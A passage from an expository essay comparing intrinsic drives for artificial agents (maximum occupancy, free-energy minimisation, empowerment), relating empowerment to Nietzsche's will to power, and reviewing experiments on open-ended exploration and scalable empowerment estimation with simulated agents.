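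Under the principle of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent avoids death only because the modeller describes death as taking its actions away. If a dead agent could still "choose" among nine commands that did nothing, the formula with $\beta=0$ would give it as high a score for variety as a living agent in an open room, although its empowerment would still be zero. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tried scoring choices by how close they are to uniformly random ones, instead of by their absolute entropy. Being dead then scores as well as being alive, and the agent soon dies.

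#### What occupancy agents do

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in four connected rooms, each five by five cells with food in one corner. The agent had up to nine moves, including staying put. It used one unit of energy per step, could store 100, and died at zero. In the main run, each step at a food source restored 10 units, and an episode lasted 50,000 steps. They compared this agent with one that earned a reward for every step it stayed alive and a tiny bonus for food. The second agent also acted at random 45% of the time, the most it could while still surviving as long as the occupancy agent.

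The occupancy agent entered all four rooms and, unless food restored very little energy, visited every cell. The survival agent spent most of its time around one food source. An agent that moved entirely at random starved before it had explored much of the rooms. When the occupancy agent was close to food and had only 5 units of energy left, it stopped varying its moves and went to eat.

In another test the agent was a mouse that had to leave its home to eat while a cat chased it. The mouse learned to clear its way to the food by leading the cat around an obstacle. It went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas an agent rewarded for survival went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits. A mouse with plenty of energy ran from the cat, but one close to starvation risked being caught to get food. The principle also worked for a simulated four-legged robot with too many possible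 states for an exact solution. The robot walked directly to distant food and wandered after eating.

The comparison with empowerment used the four rooms again. The empowered agent started in the middle of a room with 30 units of energy, and always moved to the neighbouring state with the highest five-step empowerment. It stayed around the middle of the room until its energy was low, went to the food, came back, and repeated this indefinitely. Its behaviour was much less varied than the occupancy agent's, but the occupancy agent maximises variety, so this result is weak evidence about which drive is better at keeping an agent alive. The empowered agent also looked only for the best next state. If it had planned for the sum of its future empowerment, it might have crossed to a better place in another room, though it would then have had little reason to keep moving.

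Seeking variety can also be dangerous. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave an agent a cart with a pole hinged on top, and the agent died if the pole tilted by more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The survival agent held the pole nearly upright, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side. When the motor sometimes failed on one half of the track, agents with a higher $\beta$ spent more time on that half, which could shorten their lives considerably. In another experiment, $\beta$ determined how much freedom an agent gave its pet.

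### Free-energy minimisation

The free-energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, uses a distribution $q$ that gives a high probability to an organism's preferred states, the ones it should normally be in. The "surprise" of a state is the negative logarithm of its probability under $q$. If $q$ gives a normal body temperature a probability of 99% and a dangerously low one 1%, their surprises are 0.01 and 6.64 bits. The agent acts to keep surprise low. In practice it minimises free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise and is easier to calculate.

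An agent that plans ahead minimises expected free energy. For a single step, in the version that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested, this is

$$G(s,a)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s'\mid s,a)\,\|\,q(s')\big)$$

The best action is the one whose possible outcomes most resemble the preferred distribution $q$. Homeostatic reinforcement learning is closely related, since Keramati and Gutkin note that their drive can be read as the surprise of a bodily state. If $q$ is a bell curve around a setpoint, surprise grows with the square of the distance from the setpoint. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* builds on their theory and likewise interprets choice and learning as ways to reduce surprise.

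Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective uses no randomness except to break ties. If $q$ treats all living states as equally good, outcomes are certain, and the agent plans without a time limit, the agent behaves exactly like one rewarded for staying alive. In the four rooms, even a slight preference for food kept the agent at a single food source. These tests assume the agent can observe the full state of its world. Researchers often apply the free-energy approach to agents that cannot, and such an agent may need to act to find out where it is.

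Homeostatic drive and surprise minimization differ most clearly from empowerment when an agent is well looked after but helpless. A sedated patient on life support may have every bodily variable at its setpoint. If $q$ covers only those variables, the patient has little surprise and no homeostatic drive to change anything, but also has no empowerment. Helplessness would be undesirable under $q$ only if the preferred states included being able to act.

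### Valuing bodily states by the control they give

Bodily needs and control can also form a single quantity. Ringstrom (2022), in *Reward is not Necessary*, describes a "self-preserving agent" that receives no reward signal and whose body can become trapped in a death state if it plans badly. The agent judges a plan by its "valence", the change in empowerment that the plan brings about. For a plan $\mu$ this is

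$$\text{valence}(\mu)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}_n(s_{\text{end}})-\mathcal{E}_n(s_{\text{start}})\big]$$

where the state $s$ includes the agent's body as well as its surroundings.

Suppose a thirsty animal could reach only two places before it collapsed, but any of eight after a drink. The drink raises the animal's empowerment from 1 bit to 3, so the drink's valence is 2 bits. A second drink that does not extend the animal's range has a valence of zero, as does a saccharin solution that tastes sweet but provides no energy. Keramati and Gutkin instead explain the appeal of saccharin as a mistake by an animal that estimates from taste how much a food will reduce its needs.

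Ringstrom represents each need as a state with its own limits instead of adding up rewards. *Reward is not Necessary* gives the example of a video game in which a player can carry at most 999 coins. An agent rewarded for every coin would go on counting coins it could not keep. If the purse is part of the agent's state, a coin beyond the limit changes nothing and has no value. A stomach or a battery has a similar limit.

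In *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) apply the idea to longer plans. Their agent, a honey badger, has to bring honey and flowers to a friend, drink often enough to stay alive, and find a key to a door in the mountains. The value of the key is the agent's empowerment with it minus its empowerment without it, with everything else unchanged. When they calculated empowerment over three moves, the key had value only near the door. When they calculated it over whole errands, the key had value everywhere on the map, because without it the agent could complete only one task and so had 0 bits of empowerment. This partly solves the problem of short horizons, though the search through possible sequences of errands can still grow exponentially.

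Every plan starts from the same state, so subtracting the starting empowerment does not change which plan is best, and Ringstrom's agent chooses the plan that ends with the most empowerment. The subtraction adds a measure of whether things are getting better or worse for the agent. Christov-Moore and colleagues use "valence" for changes in the agent's predicted chance of maintaining its integrity. The two kinds of valence can have opposite signs. For an agent that looks only a few steps ahead, moving from the safe room to the ridge raises its empowerment from 1 bit to 3, a positive valence in Ringstrom's sense, although it also makes an early death more likely.

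### A hungry agent between food and an open field

Christov-Moore and colleagues say that their proposal could also be explored with maximum occupancy or free-energy minimisation in place of empowerment. They suggest that all three may be forms of a more general drive towards variety, constrained by the need to keep existing. Their argument leaves the choice open, since death scores zero for both occupancy and empowerment. The drives are easier to tell apart when the agent is hungry but not yet in danger.

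Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, with food five steps to the west and a large open field five steps to the east. It can store 100 units of energy, uses one per step, and dies at zero. A meal fills its store. The agent knows all this and has 40 units left.

| Drive | What the agent does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Homeostatic drive** | Eats, then stays near the food | It is 60 units below its setpoint, and the field would do nothing to close the gap |
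| **Free energy, with a full store preferred** | Eats, then stays near the food | Being well fed is the least surprising state |
| **Empowerment, summed over the path with γ = 0.95** | Goes to the field, and returns to eat in time | The field offers more control, but starving would end all control |
| **Maximum occupancy, with γ = 0.99** | Wanders, mostly in the field, and returns to eat in time | It can vary its moves more in the field, and death would end all variety |
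| **Empowerment gain over a plan of two errands** | Eats, then goes to the field | It reaches the field with more energy, and so with more places in range |

With only 6 units left, all five agents should go straight to the food, because they have just one step to spare.

A short-sighted agent may starve even though it knows where the food is. In the table, the empowered agent measures its control two steps ahead, which gives 2.32 bits per step in the corridor and 3.70 in the field. Suppose it has reached the field with just enough energy for the ten steps back to the food. At $\gamma=0.95$ it leaves, because the control it will have after eating outweighs what it gives up on the way. At $\gamma=0.8$ it stays, because staying in the field until it dies is worth about 16 bits and going back to eat is worth about 12.

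## Nietzsche's will to power and the empowerment drive

Christov-Moore and colleagues chose empowerment from the drives that could keep a mortal agent alive. In the first version of their paper, from October 2025, they call mortal agents' strategic pursuit of control a will to power. They hold that all homeostatic agents have this will through their conatus, Spinoza's term for each thing's striving to persist in its being. In the February 2026 revision, the same section is headed "Empowerment", and the paper's title ends in "Generalization and Care" instead of "Open-Endedness and Care".

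"Will to power" is Friedrich Nietzsche's phrase, and he used the idea partly to attack Spinoza's idea of conatus. To say that agents have a will to power through their conatus is therefore to combine two ideas that Nietzsche opposed to each other. The difference could be only verbal, or it could affect what an agent with such a drive would do.

### What Nietzsche published

Nietzsche's clearest statement about self-preservation is a short passage in *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), where he warns against treating it as the basic instinct of living things. "A living thing seeks above all to discharge its strength", he writes, and self-preservation is only one of the most common indirect results. He holds that life itself is will to power. He also objects on grounds of method, because he thinks scientists should assume as few built-in purposes as possible. He considers an instinct of self-preservation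 an unnecessary one and blames it on "Spinoza's inconsistency".

Spinoza argued in his *Ethics* (1677) that nature has no purposes, but also that each thing strives, as far as it can, to persist in its being. Nietzsche apparently thought that this striving, or conatus, reintroduced purposes. Spinoza could reply that a thing's striving is its essence, not a goal. He also connected striving with power, since he thought that we feel joy when our power of acting increases. Spinoza had therefore already moved from conatus to a desire for more control, and Christov-Moore and colleagues could have done the same without Nietzsche.

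A year later, in 1887, Nietzsche went further. He wrote that wanting only to preserve oneself is a sign of distress, and that the basic instinct of life is to extend its power, often risking or even sacrificing self-preservation to do so. He thought people held the opposite view because of their own lives. Spinoza had consumption, and many naturalists came from poor families that knew how hard it was to make a living. They therefore saw a struggle for existence everywhere, although Nietzsche thought nature as a whole was abundant and wasteful. This argument is weak, because Spinoza's illness does not make him wrong about life, and natural selection also works in times of plenty, as long as some organisms leave more descendants than others.

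In the *Second Essay* of *On the Genealogy of Morality*, also from 1887, Nietzsche argues that a thing's present use is a poor guide to its origin, because stronger forces keep taking over whatever exists and putting it to new uses. One example is the hand, which people suppose came into being for grasping. He then criticises the philosopher Herbert Spencer for defining life as an increasingly effective adaptation to outside circumstances. Nietzsche objects that adaptation is mere reaction, and that Spencer overlooks the spontaneous, aggressive forces that come first. He also thinks growth can require loss. An organism may become stronger while some of its organs waste away, and he counts death among the conditions of real progress.

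In the harshest passage, from the last chapter of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche writes that life is essentially appropriation, injury and the conquest of whatever is foreign and weaker, or "putting it mildest, exploitation". He accepts that people of roughly equal strength may refrain from harming one another within a group, but says that the group itself, if it is a living one, will try to grow and gain the upper hand over others.

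It is unclear how widely Nietzsche meant the idea to apply. His most ambitious argument, in an earlier chapter of *Beyond Good and Evil*, consists largely of suppositions. He first supposes that nothing is given to us as real except our desires and passions. Good method, he says, requires us to manage with a single kind of cause if we can. If we believe that the will causes things, and that will can act only on will, we should try the hypothesis that all mechanical effects are effects of will. He then supposes that we could trace our whole instinctive life and every organic function, including nutrition and reproduction, to one basic form of will, the will to power. He concludes that we would then have the right to call all active force will to power, and that the world seen from within would be nothing else.

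Nietzsche's notebooks contain further material on the will to power, and scholars disagree about how much weight to give it. After his mental collapse in 1889, his sister and her collaborators arranged a selection of the notes into a book and published it as *The Will to Power*. The Italian scholars Giorgio Colli and Mazzino Montinari later helped to discredit the book. Nietzsche wrote the notes himself, but people also use notebooks to try out ideas or to record views they intend to refute. Bernard Reginster and John Richardson draw on the notes extensively, whereas Maudemarie Clark relies on what Nietzsche chose to publish.

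### What the will to power could be

Even Nietzsche's published books don't settle what kind of theory the will to power is. *The will to power*, a chapter by a modern scholar, lists three possibilities: it could be a way to explain behaviour, something that underlies all causal relations, or the basic category of everything that exists. Nietzsche wrote things that support each of these, and he never worked out how the idea could fit with his rejection of the will as ordinarily understood.

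Christov-Moore and colleagues need only a modest version of the will to power. Their claim covers agents that must work to keep themselves going, whether animals or suitably built robots. A stone has no sensors or actuators and so has no empowerment, although Spinoza would grant it a conatus, or striving to persist. If the suppositions in Nietzsche's argument were true, the stone would also be will to power.

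Clark argued in 1990 that Nietzsche did not believe the conclusion of that argument, which depends on the will being a cause, because he denies elsewhere that it is one. She understands the will to power as the desire to be able to satisfy one's other desires, whatever they turn out to be. On this reading, it is one human motive among several and not the essence of life. Someone who saves money without knowing what it will be for has a will to power in this sense.

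Clark's interpretation is the closest to empowerment. It is even closer to POWER, Turner and colleagues' measure of how well an agent could do on average across many possible goals. But it does not support the claim that every homeostatic agent has a will to power.

Readers often take the doctrine to include a claim about value as well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Nietzsche*, it seems to combine the proposal that creatures like us aim at more power with the inference that more power is good for us. Brian Leiter doubts both parts. He points out that Nietzsche, in *The Antichrist*, describes the will to power as something that can be lacking, so it cannot be what all life consists of. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nietzsche's Moral and Political Philosophy* (2004), Leiter also describes Nietzsche as an anti-realist about value, someone who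 denies that there are objective facts about what is good. If so, even a universal drive for power would not make power objectively good.

In Reginster's especially influential interpretation, power is the overcoming of resistance, and someone who wills power wants the overcoming itself, not just its results. For example, a chess player who wills power wants to beat opponents who could have won. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this connects power to a person's capacity to reshape their environment for their own ends, which sounds much like empowerment. But Reginster also concludes that anyone who wants to overcome resistance must want there to be resistance, so success never satisfies them for long, and the empowerment formula has no counterpart to this conclusion.

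Paul Katsafanas reaches a similar view by asking how drives work. In *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology* (2013), he explains that a Nietzschean drive disposes a person to look for opportunities to act on it, rather than just respond to a stimulus. It can also distort how they perceive a situation so that acting on it seems appropriate. In other work, he argues that such drives aim at activity itself rather than at a final state, so a person who acts on them also seeks resistance to overcome.

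For Richardson, a drive is a disposition that exists because selection favoured one of its results, and that result is the drive's goal. In his interpretation, the will to power is a feature of every drive, since each tends to expand its own activity and to gain control over other drives. Katsafanas objects to Richardson's claim that a drive's goals are also its values. An ascetic who disapproves of sex still has a strong evolved disposition towards it. Similarly, selection or a designer can dispose an agent to seek control without the agent valuing control.

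Katsafanas and Richardson both describe a person as many competing drives, while empowerment is a single number for a whole agent. The modular agents from the last section, which had a separate network for each of four needs, match this part of Nietzsche's psychology better.

*The Will to Power as Naturalist Critical Ontology* rejects the interpretations of Clark, Richardson and Reginster. It presents the will to power as Nietzsche's picture of a reality without substances, causal agents or purposes. If that is correct, the comparison with empowerment fails, because nothing in the doctrine corresponds to an agent that tries to maximise something. The comparison is worth pursuing only if the will to power is at least partly a claim about what living things do.

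### Survival as the aim or as a by-product

Christov-Moore and colleagues derive the pursuit of control from the need to persist, whereas Nietzsche treats the pursuit of power as more basic and survival as its usual result.

Thomas Hobbes anticipated the embodiment argument more closely than Nietzsche did. He wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that people restlessly seek more power because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping the means to live well that they already have. Christov-Moore and colleagues make much the same argument about an unpredictable environment, though Hobbes was mostly concerned with other people.

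In most situations the order makes no difference, because starving ends both life and control. It matters when control and safety conflict, as they did for the agent choosing between the safe room and the ridge. If survival is the aim, the agent should choose the room, however small the risk of falling from the ridge. But an agent that maximises discounted empowerment will accept some risk in return for more control. It avoids death only because death would end its control, so its self-preservation is an indirect result, as Nietzsche thought.

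A designer may therefore install the drive to help an agent survive, but the drive will not always do so. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect such agents to turn down irreversible gambles, so they would not welcome this. Nietzsche might have had more sympathy for the agent on the ridge, though he did not simply praise recklessness. In *Beyond Good and Evil*, he writes that "one must know how to conserve oneself" and calls this the best test of independence.

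Nietzsche's appeal to economy does not settle whether the striving for power explains self-preservation or the reverse. The agent in the lava world stayed alive without any penalty for dying, which supports his suspicion that a separate instinct of self-preservation can be unnecessary. But he does not explain why living things strive for power, and Christov-Moore and colleagues likewise take the striving to persist as given. Natural selection could explain either striving, but only to the extent that it helps organisms leave descendants.

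Nietzsche's distinction between use and origin also applies here. Control helps animals survive, but this does not prove that they came to want it for that reason. This is a problem for the embodiment argument as a history of the drive, but not for its conditional form, which concerns only what an agent has reason to do if it is to last.

### Strength in reserve and strength in use

For Nietzsche, a living thing discharges its strength, while potential empowerment measures control that an agent may never exert. The hiker who stays on the summit, for example, never walks any of the trails. In the first essay of the *Genealogy*, Nietzsche attacks the idea of strength held in reserve. He writes that popular morality separates strength from its expression, as if behind every strong person there were someone free to use the strength or not. He denies that any such person exists. Someone who took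 this literally would have to reject potential empowerment, because it is defined by what an agent could do.

In another passage from 1887, however, Nietzsche describes a stored quantity of force that has not yet been used. He compares it to a barrel of gunpowder, for which a person's aims are only the match. Even here, the force is under pressure to be used up, and it hardly matters how. An agent that seeks potential empowerment has no such pressure and may keep its options open indefinitely.

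Effective empowerment fits better, because it measures the influence an agent's skills actually exert, but it still measures selection among outcomes, not strength. A man who uses all his strength to lift a heavy stone every time he passes it has 0 bits of effective empowerment over the stone, because the outcome is always the same. If he has two skills, lifting the stone and leaving it, and picks one at random with equal odds, his effective empowerment is 1 bit, whether the stone is heavy or as light as a pebble.

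The maximum occupancy principle comes closer to the will to power in one respect, since it gives an agent no credit for actions it never takes. An occupancy agent that has eaten its fill keeps moving, as Nietzsche would expect of something with strength to spare. But the agent spreads its actions as widely as it can, so a person who concentrates on a narrow range of actions would score poorly by its standard. Nietzsche was also interested in such people. Katsafanas mentions Nietzsche's claim that a single drive's rise to dominance explains the development of the composer Richard Wagner.

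### Resistance and growth

Obstacles tend to lower empowerment. A door that always opens when pushed gives the agent 1 bit of control, whereas the stiff door from the second section, which opened half the time, gave only 0.32 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment will choose the easy door. On Reginster's interpretation, someone who wills power would find that door uninteresting because there is nothing to overcome.

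Some things that resist an agent add to its control. The box on the grid did so when the agent could both push it and see it, but a weightless box would have added just as much.

Resistance becomes more attractive if the agent can improve. In this example, the agent learns with practice to open the stiff door every time, while a third door stays locked whatever the agent does.

| Door | Empowerment before practice | Empowerment after practice | Gain from practice |
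|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| **Stiff** | 0.32 bits | 1 bit | 0.68 bits |
| **Locked** | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

An agent that cared only about the gain from practice would choose the stiff door. This preference resembles Nietzsche's definition of happiness in *The Antichrist*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as the feeling "that power is growing, that resistance is overcome". Ringstrom's valence also measures how much a plan changes empowerment, rather than the level of empowerment.

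A preference for growth is harder to build than this suggests. If the agent is at the easy door, it loses 0.68 bits by walking to the stiff one, and practice only restores what it lost. More generally, suppose an agent's reward at each step is the change in its empowerment, positive or negative. By the same algebra as in Keramati and Gutkin's proof, the agent can raise its discounted total reward only by raising the discounted sum of its later empowerment. An agent that maximises growth in this sense therefore behaves exactly like one that maximises its level of empowerment.

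Seeking growth in empowerment differs from seeking a high level of it if the agent counts rises and ignores falls, but the resulting behaviour is absurd. In the large empty room from the second section, such an agent would do best to step back and forth forever between a wall cell next to the corner and the neighbouring cell one step in from the wall, gaining 0.46 bits on every second move by overcoming a setback it had caused itself.

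The agent could instead get rewards only for improving on its previous best, so it would have no reason to lose control just to regain it. But its rewards would end as soon as it had moved far enough from the walls. An agent can keep growing in this sense only if there are always new things in its world to master and it can learn to master them.

### Power over others

The formula for empowerment has no separate term for other agents. They count as part of the surroundings, like weather or walls, and an agent may increase its control by commanding them, cooperating with them or avoiding them. Nietzsche gives the conquest of others a more central role, describing exploitation as a basic function of living things.

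After the Second World War, Walter Kaufmann tried to soften Nietzsche's idea of power by emphasising the many passages in which it means self-control and cultural achievement rather than domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with correcting a crude "might makes right" interpretation, but warns that his approach risks sanitising Nietzsche. Richardson distinguishes tyranny, in which a dominant drive wipes out the weaker one, from mastery, in which it allows the weaker drive some expression and redirects it to larger ends. Nietzsche prefers mastery but allows for both. An author who uses "will to power" to mean only benign control therefore omits part of what Nietzsche meant.

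In *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche writes that the noble person also helps the unfortunate, but from an excess of power and hardly ever out of pity. Christov-Moore and colleagues instead base care on shared vulnerability and on bodily signals that make one agent's distress matter to another. They say that their account goes beyond Nietzsche, but it also partly conflicts with his view. He objected to a morality of compassion because it assumes that suffering is always bad, whereas he thought it can also help a person grow.

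Nietzsche's remarks about groups also raise a difficulty for Christov-Moore and colleagues, who propose that an agent can extend the boundary of its self to include others whose future it shares. Nietzsche thought peace among a group's members was compatible with the group exploiting outsiders, so a wider self could simply mean conflict on a larger scale.

### What the name adds to the argument

Christov-Moore and colleagues present the will to power as an inspiration rather than offering an interpretation of Nietzsche. As an inspiration, the comparison has some merit. Nietzsche thought Spencer had mistaken mere reaction for life itself, and homeostasis is a clear example of reaction. Empowerment can keep motivating an agent that has already met its present needs, and in this respect it resembles the will to power more than a purely homeostatic drive does.

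The name "will to power" adds no support to the embodiment argument. None of the argument's six steps relies on a premise from Nietzsche, and he would have rejected the assumption that striving to persist is fundamental. The revised heading, "Empowerment", is therefore more accurate.

Nietzsche is more useful as a critic, because he suggests what evidence could count against treating control only as a means to survival. If animals usually gave up control when it endangered them, and explored only as much as their later needs justified, Christov-Moore and colleagues would have the better explanation. Nietzsche would have a stronger case if animals regularly risked their lives for control that brought them neither safety nor descendants. The monkeys that kept handling puzzles without a reward fit both accounts, since they may have been discharging surplus strength or may have inherited a habit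 that helped their ancestors find food.

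## Open-ended behaviour in single agents

Once an agent has eaten and is out of danger, a homeostatic drive gives it nothing more to do. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent that seeks control, and so wants to keep its options open for a long time, must learn causal models that carry over to new circumstances. They expect such an agent to keep finding new things to do. Most of the evidence comes from games, played by simulated agents and by people.

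### What counts as open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system produces a series of artifacts, which could be tools, drawings or ways of behaving, and the observer tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. The system is open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable to that observer. If $\ell(t,T)$ is the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the two conditions are

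$$\text{novelty:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{learnability:}\quad \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Novelty means that, given what the observer has seen so far, there is always a later artifact that is harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the series always makes a given artifact easier to predict. Suppose someone has followed an inventor's work for ten weeks. Their predictions are off by 3 points for week 20 and by 5 for week 30, so the later work is harder to predict. After 20 weeks, their predictions for week 30 are off by only 2 points, so they have learned from the additional inventions. If this pattern continues, the inventor's work is open-ended to them.

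A television showing static fails the test for novelty because the observer soon learns that all patterns are equally likely, and after that nothing gets harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new kind of noise, it keeps surprising the observer but fails the test for learnability, because seeing the earlier kinds doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

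Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them, but an engineering student could find them both novel and learnable.

Open-endedness can also be temporary. Google DeepMind trained an agent called AdA to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible variants. AdA kept acquiring new abilities for about a month and then levelled off, because the tasks were not rich enough and its neural network was not large enough. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended.

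To show that an empowered agent is open-ended, a researcher would have to choose an observer and a kind of artifact beforehand, such as the agent's behaviour after each day of training. The observer would then predict later behaviour from the record so far. Its errors should be larger for days further ahead and shrink as the record gets longer, for as long as the experiment lasts. One impressive behaviour, such as building a shelter, would not be enough to show that the agent is open-ended.

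### Why control might lead to discovery

Empowerment seems at first to predict the opposite of open-ended behaviour. The agent that started in the corner of a large empty room took four steps and then had no reason to move again. More generally, an agent that fully understands an unchanging world can find the states that give it the most control and settle into a routine around them. It will keep doing new things only if its world, body or knowledge keeps changing.

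The psychologist Alison Gopnik has proposed that seeking control increases knowledge. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen et al., 2025), which she co-wrote, starts from the interventionist theory of causation, according to which X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. An agent that seeks empowerment looks for actions it can vary to change what happens in matching ways, so it is looking for causal relations. A child who discovers that moving a stick moves whatever it touches can later use the stick to fetch a toy.

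Yiu and colleagues conclude that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment, and that increasing empowerment leads to a more accurate model. People can increase their empowerment by finding out how the world works or by adding causal relations to it, as engineers did when they built cars that move when the driver presses a pedal.

Improving a causal model does not necessarily increase empowerment as measured in bits. Suppose a child believes that clapping turns on a lamp that is really on a timer. Learning the truth improves the child's causal model but lowers their estimate of their own control from 1 bit to 0, while their actual control remains 0 bits throughout. Similarly, knowing that the moon causes the tides gives nobody control over them. The link between causal learning and empowerment holds better for effective empowerment, because an agent can hardly use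 a causal relation on purpose until it has learned it in some form.

Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that the existing mathematics does not fully capture the connection. The standard theory of causal models treats experiments as coming from outside the model, so it does not explain why a learner tries one experiment instead of another. Reinforcement learning explains how agents choose actions but usually gives them no way to build a causal model from the results. People constantly go back and forth between choosing actions and building causal models.

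An agent needs a model of what its actions do to calculate its empowerment, which is partly why Mantiuk and colleagues combined empowerment with information gain. In *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021) tested whether a reward for control could on its own encourage exploration. Their agent had two networks that predicted its next observation, and only one of them knew which action the agent had taken. The agent earned a bonus equal to how much knowing the action improved the prediction. They compared it with an agent that earned a bonus for unfamiliar observations and another that had no bonus. All three also received a reward for reaching a goal. The table gives the average number of steps each agent needed to master three small worlds, over ten runs.

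| World | No bonus | Bonus for unfamiliarity | Bonus for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three rooms joined by doors** | 6.7 million | 0.33 million | 0.67 million |
| **A locked door and its key** | 2.8 million | 1.2 million | 2.7 million |
| **A corridor with a key at one end and a ball behind a locked door at the other** | 0.25 million | 0.28 million | 0.21 million |

The bonus for control helped a great deal in the first world and slightly in the third, where it also beat the bonus for unfamiliarity. The differences in the second world were not statistically significant. So seeking control can lead to useful exploration, but not reliably. The experiment measured how fast agents reached a goal that somebody else had set, and ended when they reached it.

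### Building in a world of blocks

An agent can also keep its situation changing by rebuilding its surroundings. In the 2014 experiments with lava, the agent dug caves and built dams without being told to. Salge and colleagues also found that agents with different bodies left recognisably different structures behind. They compare this to an explorer who finds the ruins of Machu Picchu and can tell at once that humans built them, because the stairs and doors fit human bodies.

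Agents with the same body also found different ways to deal with the lava, partly by chance. Each agent estimated its empowerment from 1,000 random sequences of actions, so it could overlook places that few sequences reach. An agent is almost certain to find a place that one random sequence in 100 reaches, but the probability falls to 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) if only one in 1,000 does, and to about 10% at one in 10,000. The same move could therefore look better in one trial than in another, so one agent might end up on an island and another in a cave.

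But this variety is between trials. An open-ended agent would have to keep producing new structures within a single life, even after it had dealt with the lava.

### Estimating control from skills

The agent in the block world had an exact model of its small, predictable environment and could count the places it reached. In a larger world, an agent has to learn what its actions do while it seeks control, and for years the available methods could not handle this well.

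VIM, a method that Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende published in 2015, tries to use the agent's starting and final states to reconstruct every action in between. The survival game Crafter has 17 actions, which makes about 10³⁷ possible sequences of 30 actions, and many of them end in the same state. VIM also has to learn which sequences to try. In the experiments in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, errors in the reconstruction made this choice unstable, which spoiled the data the agent collected next. A later method, LatentGCE, predicts forwards instead. It learns a simplified description of the world in which empowerment has an exact formula, but the agent has to experience a wide range of action sequences in the most empowered places, which gets harder as bodies and worlds become more complicated.

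Both methods measure open-loop empowerment, whereas the method in *Scaling Empowered Agents* uses skills that react to what the agent senses. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) had used skills to calculate a lower bound on empowerment over short horizons, and stacked several levels of skills to reach much longer horizons. Its simulated ants learned skills that covered more than 100 times the area reached in earlier work. *Scaling Empowered Agents* adds a separate policy that searches for the best places from which to use such skills.

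It has four parts, which all learn at the same time.

1. The agent picks a skill $z$ at random in some state $s_0$, and the skill policy carries it out.
2. A classifier sees $s_0$ and a later state $s_+$, and guesses which skill the agent was using.
3. The skill policy earns a reward when the classifier recognises the skill, so it learns to make different skills lead to different outcomes.
4. The classifier's average score serves as an estimate of the empowerment of $s_0$. The potential policy receives this estimate as its reward and learns to reach states where it is high.

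The estimate is a lower bound because

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2\frac{q(z\mid s_0,s_+)}{p(z)}\Big]\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{eff}}(s_0,\pi)\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{pot}}(s_0)$$

$p(z)$ is the probability of picking the skill, and $q(z\mid s_0,s_+)$ is the probability the classifier gives it afterwards. For the hiker with eight skills that lead to eight villages, $p(z)$ is 1/8. A classifier that always identifies the skill with certainty scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If it always gives the correct skill a probability of 1/2, it scores 2 bits, and if it does no better than chance, it scores 0 bits. A poor classifier makes the estimate too low, and so do poor skills. In practice, neural networks only approximate these averages, so the inequality may not hold exactly.

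The potential policy maximises the discounted sum of these estimates along its path. An agent in a large world cannot practise its skills from every state, so the researchers divide each episode into two stages. The potential policy runs for the first 100 steps. The agent then picks one skill at random and follows it until the episode ends, for up to 900 steps in Crafter and 300 in the simulated robot worlds, so it practises its skills in the places that the potential policy is learning to reach. When the researchers trained the two policies separately instead, the potential policy often ended up far from its best positions. The drawback of practising this way is that the agent learns little about places that the potential policy never visits and may underrate them.

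### Ants, balls and blocks

The researchers first tried the method on simulated robots. In one world, a four-legged "ant" was in a closed arena with a ball. When they calculated empowerment over everything the ant could sense, including its joints, it walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there, then used its skills to move outwards in different directions. When they counted only the ball's position, the ant walked to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. In another world, a robot gripper moved behind three cubes in a corner and stayed close to them, where it could knock them in different directions.

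VIM and LatentGCE did much worse. Under both, the ant barely moved when the calculation included everything it could sense. With LatentGCE, the ant sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where the ant had less control over it. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the older methods, because their full code was not public and the researchers had to write their own versions. On two simpler problems, though, these versions behaved as earlier work had reported.

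A high empowerment estimate did not always mean useful control. With one type of classifier, the estimate rose while the ant hardly moved, because the classifier learned to recognise skills from very small changes in the ant's state. The robot hand with a million distinguishable positions inside a millimetre has the same problem. The researchers reduced the problem by adding noise to the classifier's input states, so it had to rely on larger differences. They also judged the agents by separate measures, such as the distance between the ant and the ball.

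These results fit the theory well, but the potential policy did not behave in an open-ended way. It found a good position and stayed there, so an observer could soon predict what it would do next.

### Survival and tools in Crafter

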